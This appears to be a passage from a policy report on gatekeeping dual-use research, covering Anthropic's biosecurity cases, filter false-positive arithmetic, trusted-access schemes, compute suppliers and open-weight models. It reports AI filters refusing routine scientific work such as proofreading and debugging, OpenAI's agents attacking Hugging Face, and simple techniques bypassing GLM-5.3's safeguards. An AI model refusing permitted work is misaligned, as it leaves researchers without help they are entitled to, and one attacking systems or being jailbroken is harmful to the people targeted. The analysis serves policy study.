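That same month, Anthropic found that a researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The research could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early, but it could also produce a virus capable of causing a pandemic. The researcher had a credible institutional background. They had used two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on its stronger models block such work. Anthropic estimated that the two models had provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning.

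The classifier did not block the third case. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. The stated aim was to find genes that help the virus disable the immune system, and to confirm that removing one made the virus milder. The same knowledge would also help someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous.

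The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher was looking for painkillers and other medicines by cataloguing animal venoms and building software to improve molecules based on them. Some of these molecules could also be starting points for paralysing agents. Another researcher was redesigning toxins on a computer for a national research programme, also largely for medical uses. The classifier let most of this work continue because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were experts working on new compounds.

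Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from countries it does not serve, so it did not have to decide whether their research was dangerous. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken that rule, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would have banned them.

### Why the company could not settle the question

*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz, 2026), a New York Times story, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on the chikungunya case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." The company erred on the side of caution because missing a real weapons project could be disastrous.

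Asking scientists what their research is for might not reveal a dangerous project, even if they answer honestly, because they may not know. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's purpose.

Better evidence doesn't always produce agreement. The members of NSABB, the US biosecurity board, had months to consider the full bird-flu manuscripts and still disagreed about whether to publish Fouchier's. An AI company usually sees only a user's messages and account details.

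Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in what it calls adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science. A scientist's connection to such an institution may justify a closer look, but it is weak evidence of a weapons project.

All of these accounts come from Anthropic, which imposed the bans and chose the five cases. The scientists have not publicly given their side. Withholding their names may protect them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the accounts. Anthropic uses the cases to argue for trusted access, which it was already setting up for its most capable models.

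Two outside experts reviewed the report before publication, though not necessarily the conversations behind it. One of them, the former Pentagon official Andrew Weber, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI, according to Volz. His claim is much stronger than Anthropic's, and the published evidence does not establish it.

### Nine true alarms and 10,000 false ones

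Even an accurate filter will mostly flag harmless people if dangerous ones are rare enough. Suppose a vendor has a million users, 10 of whom are planning something dangerous. Its filter catches 90 per cent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag nine dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
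- Chance that a flagged user is dangerous: 9 ÷ 10,009 ≈ 0.09 per cent, or about one in 1,100

These numbers are invented, but any filter that looks for something very rare has this problem. If the filter catches nine of the ten dangerous users, it can wrongly flag no more than nine of the 999,990 harmless ones, or most of the users it flags will be harmless.

A vendor's response to a flagged user should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Banning everyone the filter flagged would cut off about 10,000 harmless people to stop nine dangerous ones. Investigating each user for half an hour would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Sending a request to a weaker model takes much less effort, and a harmless user loses only a better answer. A vendor can therefore reasonably block a request on evidence that would be far too weak to justify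 a ban.

A second filter would probably help less than it seems, because its mistakes are likely to be related to the first filter's. A virologist who sets off one filter by writing about viruses may well set off the next for the same reason. If the second filter were as accurate as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, running it on the flagged users would leave about eight dangerous users and 100 harmless ones flagged.

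The 1 per cent in this example is a share of users. If a filter instead wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless requests at random, someone who sent 100 harmless requests would have a 63 per cent chance of being blocked at least once. An AI agent can send that many in a single task. Scientists in sensitive fields would probably be blocked more often, because more of their requests resemble those the filter is meant to block.

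### How often the filters fire

There are few public figures on filters in actual use, and most measure how often a filter is triggered rather than how often it is wrong. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. It had set them to be cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests. The figure combines correct and mistaken blocks, and covers other subjects besides biology.

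Outside testers found higher block rates on harder questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 handed roughly 8 per cent of tasks, mostly science questions, to a weaker model. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Both testers were measuring the model's abilities, so these blocks prevented no harm.

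Anthropic would not necessarily count blocks on legitimate research as errors. It defines a false positive as a block on content outside the topics it means to restrict. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that its Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development questions. If the filter blocks a chemist's request for help with a new painkiller, it is working as intended. The company could therefore reduce its false-positive rate to zero and still turn away thousands of legitimate scientists.

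By its own definition, Anthropic has made some progress. In September, it reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. It expected the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless or borderline requests.

Missed cases are even harder to count, because a vendor doesn't know about the dangerous users it failed to notice. It can test a filter on requests written by its own staff, but real users may write quite different ones. The smallpox-family and toxin cases show that a filter can operate as designed and still let worrying research through.

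Switching models can also affect the results. A scientist who runs the same analysis on 500 proteins might get some answers from Fable and others from Opus, and mistake a difference between the models for a difference between the proteins. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, recommends recording the exact model and every switch.

### Scientists refused ordinary help

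On OpenAI's user forum, people who describe themselves as researchers complain that its filters block routine work. In the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan says the filter blocked the answer to a question about whether the acidity inside cells changes during a viral infection. Another user wanted help only with proofreading and polishing a manuscript they had already written. A third left Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, working overnight before a deadline and found that it had stopped with a safety warning.

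In a second thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user complains that the blocks became much more common after OpenAI released GPT-5.6. The user had trouble debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results.

These complaints can't show how common the problem is, because people whose requests went through had little reason to post. Nobody has checked who the users are or exactly what they asked, either. But if the descriptions are accurate, blocking some of these requests is hard to justify on safety grounds. For example, correcting the spelling in a finished manuscript gives its author no new biological knowledge.

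OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. It relaxes the safeguards for customers it has vetted. The forum users knew about this option because the warning on their screens told them to apply, but several complained that they couldn't get access as individuals.

### What OpenAI checks and what it unlocks

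Trusted access can reduce false alarms without making the filter better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. In the earlier example, suppose the vendor could vet 9,000 of the 10,000 harmless users it had flagged and exempt them from the filter. The filter would then flag about 1,000 harmless users and the same nine dangerous ones, so roughly one flagged user in 110 would be dangerous. This assumes that no dangerous user passes the vetting. The scheme also wouldn't help the 1,000 harmless users still outside it.

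OpenAI runs separate schemes for cybersecurity and biology, and they differ most in who can apply.

| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| What OpenAI considers | Identity, trustworthiness, risk, intended use, and what the applicant could do for cybersecurity | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, research purpose and internal controls |
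| What approval unlocks | Fewer refusals for defensive work, with a more permissive model for some users | Use of OpenAI's main models for approved biology research |
| Main limits | Only systems the user owns or has permission to test | Only the uses described in the approved application |

The cybersecurity scheme had three levels when OpenAI described it in May 2026. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 got the standard safeguards. Approved users could get more help with finding security flaws, analysing malicious software and checking fixes. For example, they could ask for working code to exploit a published flaw and run it against a test system. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for a smaller group whose work included authorised attacks on live systems. OpenAI still blocked malicious activity such as stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems.

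OpenAI learns more from these checks about the user than about the target. A respected security company could still attack a network without permission, or mistype an address and attack the wrong one. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission.

The group with the network agent could apply as individuals or through the university. It might need only the middle level of access to find security holes, but it would probably need GPT-5.5-Cyber to test whether the agent can exploit them. Neither approval nor payment guarantees access to that model. A hospital couldn't use the finished agent through the university's account and would have to apply for itself, because OpenAI bars approved customers from extending their access to outsiders.

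OpenAI requires more of applicants to its biology scheme. According to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses can include vaccine and drug development, genome analysis and supervised teaching. The organisation needs policies on misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person to oversee access. It must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover certain legal costs if someone breaks the terms. OpenAI can suspend access at its "sole discretion" without a refund. Organisations that want its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, have to apply separately.

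A drug company or a large university probably has most of these controls already. A small college might have to create them for one laboratory, and a scientist who pays for a personal account can't create them alone. The virologist in Taiwan had a university post, but the university had no institutional account. The scheme can therefore exclude qualified people because their employer has not bought the product.

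Anthropic has similar programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and biology as available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic says it has been setting up its life-sciences programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August. IntuitionLabs reported that the programme was still invitation-only in early September. Anthropic now states in its usage policy that users may be able to apply.

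### Universities as guarantors

*Know Your Scientist*, the proposal to admit only researchers whom an institution vouches for, would move much of the vetting from vendors to employers. Feldman and colleagues wrote it for specialised biology tools, but the same approach could work for general models. They divide the checks into three tiers:

| Tier | Who does the work | What they look for | Main weakness |
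|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional approval | The researcher's institution, from a list the vendor trusts | Identity, role and a legitimate purpose | A trusted institution can vouch for the wrong person |
| Output screening | The vendor | Designs that resemble known dangers | New designs may not resemble anything known |
| Behaviour monitoring | The vendor | Use that does not fit the declared research | A patient insider can stay within the expected pattern |

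The second and third tiers depend on information from the first. If a researcher has declared a flu vaccine project, the vendor should expect designs that look like flu proteins, and can let the work continue after a review. If the declared project is about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy, the researcher would need to explain the same designs. An ordinary filter could not distinguish the two cases because the protein is the same. The vendor could freeze a suspicious result immediately, but Feldman and colleagues want a person to review the evidence before anyone loses access.

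This is a sensible use of context, but it works best against a lone impostor, and Anthropic's cases mostly involved scientists with apparent institutional backing. A military research institute would presumably vouch for the people working on its own project. The vendor would then have to decide whether to trust the institute, which in practice may mean deciding whether to trust its government. Feldman and colleagues accept that a well-resourced state could also set up a front institution.

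Vendors could set stricter access requirements for more dangerous tools. A small protein model might be open to many institutions, while a model that can design whole genomes might be open only to those with proven oversight. Vendors could look for a biosafety committee, a record of compliance or government research funding. A small institution that does harmless computational work may have none of these, so it could lose access to the best tools even if its scientists are careful.

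Independent researchers could ask an institution to sponsor them. The sponsor would check the person and the project, and any misuse would damage its standing with vendors. An institution that repeatedly vouched for problematic users could lose access for all its staff, so a university would have little reason to sponsor a stranger. Feldman and colleagues would also treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, which seems unfair, since a university might refuse simply because it has no time to check.

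The proposed list of excluded users would make mistakes more serious, because a scientist wrongly banned by one company could lose access to every tool whose owner uses the list. Yet Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and review deadlines to each company. If the scientist won an appeal at the first company, the proposal would not require the others to restore access.

Feldman and colleagues argue that people without an institution have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic virus. This argument is reasonable for the most dangerous tools but much weaker for general models, which researchers also use to debug code and correct spelling. A vendor could require an institution's approval for advanced virus design and still let an independent researcher use the same model for routine work, provided its filter could distinguish the two.

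An American doctoral student on the OpenAI forum suggested vetting individuals once a year, using identity checks, background checks and evidence such as university transcripts, grant records and publications. This would help scientists whose universities have no account with the vendor, but it would still favour people with formal qualifications, and the student admitted that background checks would be harder outside the United States. OpenAI already vets individuals for cybersecurity, so this is evidently possible. It may want biology users to have an institution behind them because the worst outcome is a pandemic, but it could still accept individuals for lower-risk biology.

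## Can suppliers of computing power see and stop risky projects?

A scientist whom OpenAI turns away can rent chips and run an open-weight model on them. No model vendor then sees the requests, so the chip supplier becomes the gatekeeper closest to the work. It can stop the project at once by closing the account. But it usually knows much less about the project than a model vendor would, and few suppliers have rules about dangerous research.

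### What the terms forbid

The three largest cloud companies ban crime and attacks on other people's computers, but not dangerous research as such. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2021), prohibits only six things in its general policy, including encouraging "violence, terrorism, or other serious harm" and violating the security of any network. Google Cloud bans distributing viruses and other destructive software, and its only clause on weapons applies to its mapping service. Microsoft bans unauthorised access to networks and devices, along with spam and cryptocurrency mining. None of the three policies mentions biology, so a customer who used rented chips to design a more infectious virus might break no specific rule.

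Cloud companies can be stricter about the AI services they run themselves. AWS (2025) forbids users of its AI services from bypassing safety filters, and customers must describe their intended uses if AWS asks. Those rules probably don't apply to a researcher who rents only the chips and installs an open-weight model.

Some specialist suppliers have a rule that directly affects the university group with the network agent. CoreWeave rents out chips for AI, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) bans "security or malware research" without written consent. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) of TensorDock, a smaller supplier, has almost the same clause and also offers appeals. SF Compute runs a marketplace for chips by the hour. Its *Terms of Service* (2025) ban "unlawful, fraudulent, offensive or obscene activity" and the storage of malicious code, but do not mention research.

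Publicly funded computing works more like a grant. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which covers a network of American research computers, allows scientists to use them only for the work described in their approved request. Scientists must also give verifiable information about who they are and where they work.

| Supplier | Rule most relevant to the network agent | Must the group get approval for the project first? |
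|---|---|---|
| AWS | No violating the security of any network | No |
| Google Cloud | No distributing destructive software | No |
| Microsoft | No unauthorised access to networks or devices | No |
| CoreWeave | No security research without written consent | Yes |
| TensorDock | No security research without written permission | Yes |
| SF Compute | No storing or sending malicious code | No |
| ACCESS | Only work that fits the approved request | Yes |

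ACCESS reserves its computers for "open research intended for publication". NERSC, a supercomputing centre funded by the US Department of Energy, has a similar rule and also bans military uses. These rules stop companies from using public machines for private gain, but they fit badly with a project whose results are too dangerous to publish in full.

The commercial suppliers can penalize customers but make few promises to check what they do. CoreWeave reserves the right to investigate suspected violations but has "no obligation" to do so, and AWS says only that it may investigate. If the group didn't ask CoreWeave for consent, the company might never find out.

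### What a supplier can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what suppliers of computing power know about their customers. They drew on privacy policies and interviews with large and small suppliers.

| Information | Does the supplier normally have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details and internet address | Yes | Often, by giving false details |
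| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| How hard each chip is working | Some suppliers do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Code and training data | No | The supplier does not normally look |

A supplier can often guess from technical records what kind of work a customer is doing. Training a very large model keeps thousands of chips busy fairly steadily, with little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software used records from more than 3,000 jobs to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy.

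They doubt that the method would work as well in a commercial data centre. Researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the software. Even an error rate of 5 per cent might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The software also identifies a model's type but not its purpose. A protein model that designs vaccines could produce much the same pattern as one that designs toxins.

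In the case of the network agent, the supplier might see a few chips running a language model and a burst of connections to a hospital's address. But it would know no more than a model vendor about whether the hospital had consented.

Suppliers partly choose, for commercial reasons, not to know what their customers are doing. A drug company would hesitate to rent machines from a supplier that read its files, so the large cloud companies promise confidentiality. NERSC, which makes no such promise, "actively monitors the content of all activities" on its systems and can open any file without the user's consent. SF Compute also reserves the right to monitor customers' data to check that they are following its terms, though this doesn't show how often it does so.

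A supplier would learn a lot more by reading the customer's files, but not necessarily the customer's purpose, as Anthropic found with the chikungunya research. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove particular facts, such as which data they used to train a model, without showing the supplier anything else.

### A month on 1,000 chips

Because suppliers can measure computing power reliably, lawmakers have used it as a rough sign of how dangerous a model might be. They count the arithmetic operations needed to train it. Suppose a laboratory rents 1,000 chips for 30 days. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, but spends much of its time waiting for data and so achieves only 40 per cent of that:

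1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10^24 operations

The bill would be about $1.4 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. The supplier would certainly notice such a customer, but the project would be well below the main legal thresholds. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk and puts extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The laboratory would need about 96,000 chips to pass California's threshold in a month.

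Many risky projects would need far less. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training as six times the number of model parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text or DNA the model learns from. The first two projects in the table below are invented examples to which this rule applies. ESM3 is a real protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024.

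| Project or threshold | Operations | Time on the 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens | 4 × 10^19 | Under 2 minutes |
| Training a DNA model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^21 | About 4 hours |
| Training the largest version of ESM3 | About 10^24 | About a month |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | About 9½ months |
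| California's threshold | 10^26 | About 8 years |

The laboratory could do the fine-tuning on eight chips in an afternoon. That job might be the dangerous one, because the AI Security Institute warned that fine-tuning could restore knowledge a developer had deliberately left out of a biology model. The group with the network agent might not train anything. It could download a finished model and work only on the software that directs the attacks.

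A lower threshold for biology would cover more of the specialised models. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered ESM3 but not the small DNA model in the table. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A threshold of 10^21 would cover the small model too, but it would also cover anyone who kept eight chips busy for four days. Suppliers would then have a long list of mostly harmless customers and no easy way to pick out the dangerous ones.

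### Cloud companies as inspectors

Heim and colleagues want governments to make suppliers help regulate the most advanced models, because new abilities, and the dangers that come with them, are likely to appear first in models that need a great deal of computing power. Few customers train such models, so the checks would leave most researchers alone. Governments already use private companies in this way, requiring banks to look for suspicious payments and airlines to check who their passengers are.

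The proposal gives suppliers four jobs: protecting models from theft, keeping records, checking customers' claims and cutting off those who break the rules. Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before a very large training run. A customer tells the supplier that it will train ten small models, which need no notice. The supplier compares this claim with its own records of chip activity. If the activity looks like one large training run, the supplier asks for an explanation and can refer the case to the regulator. It could also refuse to provide the chips until the customer proves it has notified the government.

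Using what suppliers know seems a good idea because regulators would otherwise depend heavily on what AI companies report about themselves. Suppliers bill customers for the chips they rent, so a customer can hardly hide how many it has rented. Suppliers could start without a law by writing safety conditions into their contracts.

A customer could still split a training run among several suppliers, much as money launderers split a payment to stay below a reporting limit. Suppliers would have to combine their records to notice. Customers could also move to a country with weaker rules, so Heim and colleagues think the scheme needs international agreement. Many leading AI companies own their data centres or have close ties to a cloud company. Heim and colleagues would require such companies to count their internal use too, but inspections are less convincing when a company inspects itself or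 a partner.

A supplier can easily close a whole account, but Heim and colleagues found that it can't identify and stop one dangerous model without seeing the customer's code or data. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a supplier monitoring only chip and power use would have struggled to distinguish the attack from the company's other work. It could have shut down everything OpenAI was running on its machines, but few suppliers would do that to a major customer on suspicion alone.

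### The stalled rule on customers' identities

The US Commerce Department tried to give cloud companies part of this role. In January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule on foreign customers of American cloud services, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, cloud companies would have had to verify those customers' identities, make sure that foreign resellers ran identity programmes too, and report certain transactions involving large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

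In its comments, i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected to the rule. It argued that the department had no coherent definition of the services it wanted to cover and had not explained what an adequate identity programme would involve. It also complained that the rule ignored which companies have access to customer information. It wanted the department to develop industry-vetted programmes for deterring abuse before imposing the rule.

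The rule does not seem to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists it as proposed but not enacted, though the entry relies on a copy from March 2025. By then, Trump had revoked the October 2023 order, which removed much of the basis for the reports on AI models. The identity checks come from an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department might still be able to revive them.

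No clear replacement for the identity checks has emerged. The bill to extend export controls to remote access, which the House passed in January 2026, may come closest, because a cloud company would need to know who its foreign customers were to comply. A separate draft rule would have required American approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, but would not have replaced the identity checks. The Commerce Department withdrew it in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

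Even if the 2024 rule had taken effect, its checks would not have covered an American university, because they applied only to foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers, but only those using enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Neither version would have covered the group with the network agent.

### How Microsoft learned about an Israeli unit's data

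Knowing a customer's identity may not be enough to detect misuse. Microsoft knew the Israeli military was a customer, but it learned from journalists that a military unit might be breaking Microsoft's terms. The case involved surveillance rather than research, but it shows how a supplier can discover misuse.

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm and stated that its standard terms prohibited such use. The October 2026 version of its acceptable-use list doesn't mention mass surveillance by name, but it forbids customers to violate the rights of others.

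The reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages rather than the unit's files, because the company had promised its customers privacy. These records supported parts of the report, including evidence about the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the unit's services. In his *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked *The Guardian*, whose outside sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

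Microsoft therefore had relevant evidence in its records, but needed outsiders to tell it what to look for. It was also under unusual pressure to look. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance* reports that the Associated Press had published its own investigation in February and that a dozen Microsoft employees had been fired or arrested after protests. A small research project would probably not attract that much attention, so its supplier might never have a reason to check.

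The cut-off came seven weeks after the first *Guardian* article. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that article, according to a later *Guardian* report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

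## How easily can blocked work go elsewhere?

The Israeli unit that lost its Microsoft services planned to move to Amazon's cloud, according to *The Guardian*'s sources. Researchers whose work is blocked often have alternatives too. A refusal ends a project only if they can't find another model, machine, sponsor or publisher, or a country with looser rules.

| Who refuses | Where the work can go | A known case |
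|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | An open-weight model | Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in |
| Supplier of computing power | A rival supplier, or the group's own chips | The Israeli unit reportedly planned to move to Amazon |
| Public funder | A company, a charity or private savings | Martin Cline used non-federal money for his DNA experiments |
| Venue | Another conference, a preprint server or a website | 446 papers flagged at ICLR reappeared in later versions |
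| An institution or authority at home | Another country | Cline treated his patients in Israel and Italy |

Most of these are single cases, so they show that a route exists but not how many researchers take it. Resubmission is the exception.

Displacement can make up for a vendor's mistake. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because the safeguards on the leading American models had blocked its investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The vendors had in effect refused to help the victim of an attack.

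A gatekeeper can sometimes keep influence over work that moves elsewhere, as NIH did with Cline because he still wanted its grants. But a vendor that closes an account has no such influence over someone who no longer needs its model.

Using private chips is also becoming more realistic. *Open-weight models*, from the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models within a year. A group that can wait that long may not need a cloud company.

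### Why 30 per cent blocked can mean 6 per cent stopped

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows how much displacement matters:

share of risky work stopped = reach × detection × (1 − displacement)

Here detection is the share of covered work that the gatekeeper notices and blocks, and displacement is the share of blocked work that continues elsewhere. Suppose a vendor's rules cover 60 per cent of risky work, the vendor detects half of that, and 80 per cent of the blocked work moves:

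0.60 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.06

The vendor blocks 30 per cent of the risky work but stops only 6 per cent, because 80 per cent of what it blocks moves elsewhere. Perfect detection would raise the share stopped to 12 per cent. Reducing displacement to 60 per cent would do the same without blocking any more users.

The formula leaves out people who never start a project because they expect a refusal. It also treats the three shares as unrelated, although a stricter filter might drive more users away before the vendor notices them. It counts a project that moves as a complete failure for the gatekeeper, even if the project finishes six months late with a weaker model.

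Several gatekeepers together should stop more risky work than one alone. If four of them each independently stopped 6 per cent of it, they would together stop 1 − 0.94⁴, or about 22 per cent. But their misses are probably related, because a group with private money, its own chips, an open-weight model and a website can avoid all four.

Suppose the gatekeepers cannot affect 90 per cent of risky projects. A gatekeeper that stops 6 per cent of all risky projects must then be stopping 60 per cent of the remaining tenth. Four such gatekeepers together would stop about 97 per cent of that tenth, which is less than 10 per cent of all risky work. A fifth would add almost nothing unless it could affect the other 90 per cent.

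Gatekeepers of the same kind can make it harder for blocked work to go elsewhere by refusing the same projects. If every major vendor refuses a project, the researchers can't switch to another major vendor's model, though they may still have an open-weight one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The value of switching to an open-weight model depends on how good it is. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index designed to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

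Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October report for Epoch AI, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on earlier tests by the AI Security Institute, puts the previous version, GLM-5.2, four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. For most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months.

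How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Perhaps some developers tune their models to the public questions. If so, the three-month estimate may understate how far behind the best open-weight models are.

A researcher who switches also leaves most of the vendor's safeguards behind. AISI met few refusals in its tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI, a non-profit, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given,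 according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What a few months are worth to a defender

A delay gives defenders a chance to use a new ability before attackers have it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models such as GLM-5.3 became widely available. Z.ai added to the delay by temporarily withholding GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

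Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. Some software companies sped up their fixes, and Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many as usual. But a published fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

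A hospital that installs updates three months late could waste all of a three-month head start. To benefit from the head start, defenders have to deliver and install fixes faster, as well as find more flaws.

In late October, a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working". It is unclear how much of the wave was due to open-weight models, because defenders with closed models were finding flaws at the same time.

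The same delay may help less in biology. The team that redesigned toxins with AI needed ten months to improve how DNA orders are screened, which is longer than the current gap in either general ability or cybersecurity. AISI also warns that its cybersecurity results don't show how large the gap is in other fields.

### GPT-4chan

A platform that distributes models can also act as a gatekeeper, but only until people have copied the model. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan. He made it by further training GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on posts from a section of the message board 4chan known for racism and other hate speech. His bots then wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board over a few days, without telling users they were bots. He had meant to write a paper but announced the project in a video instead, so no conference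 reviewed it.

Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download. The company had no content policy for such a case. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first left the model up. He explained, in comments quoted in the AI Incident Database, that Kilcher had warned people about the model's problems and that researchers might learn from it. Hugging Face disabled the feature that let visitors try the model on the website, then restricted downloads, and finally blocked them.

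By the time the model was blocked, people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere, according to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. The block made the model harder for casual visitors to find but could not remove the copies already in circulation. A statement condemning the project later gathered 360 signatures, but it could not remove those copies either.

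Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the company's tool for restricting downloads was not ready. One employee later wrote that the company should probably have asked him to wait.

Kilcher argued that nobody had shown GPT-4chan could cause any harm that older models could not. The Gradient replied that a ready-made model saves a would-be harasser a lot of work. Both points seem right, and together they suggest the late block did a little good. Hugging Face has since written detailed rules. By 2023 they covered code designed to gain unauthorised access to computers, so the platform might now refuse to host the university group's network agent.

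### Licences that forbid misuse

Some developers let anyone download a model but attach a licence that lists forbidden uses. The OpenRAIL licences, for example, forbid attempts to predict criminality. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Of the almost 650,000 that had a licence, about 12 per cent had one that restricted uses, while 61.5 per cent had an ordinary open-source licence with no such restrictions.

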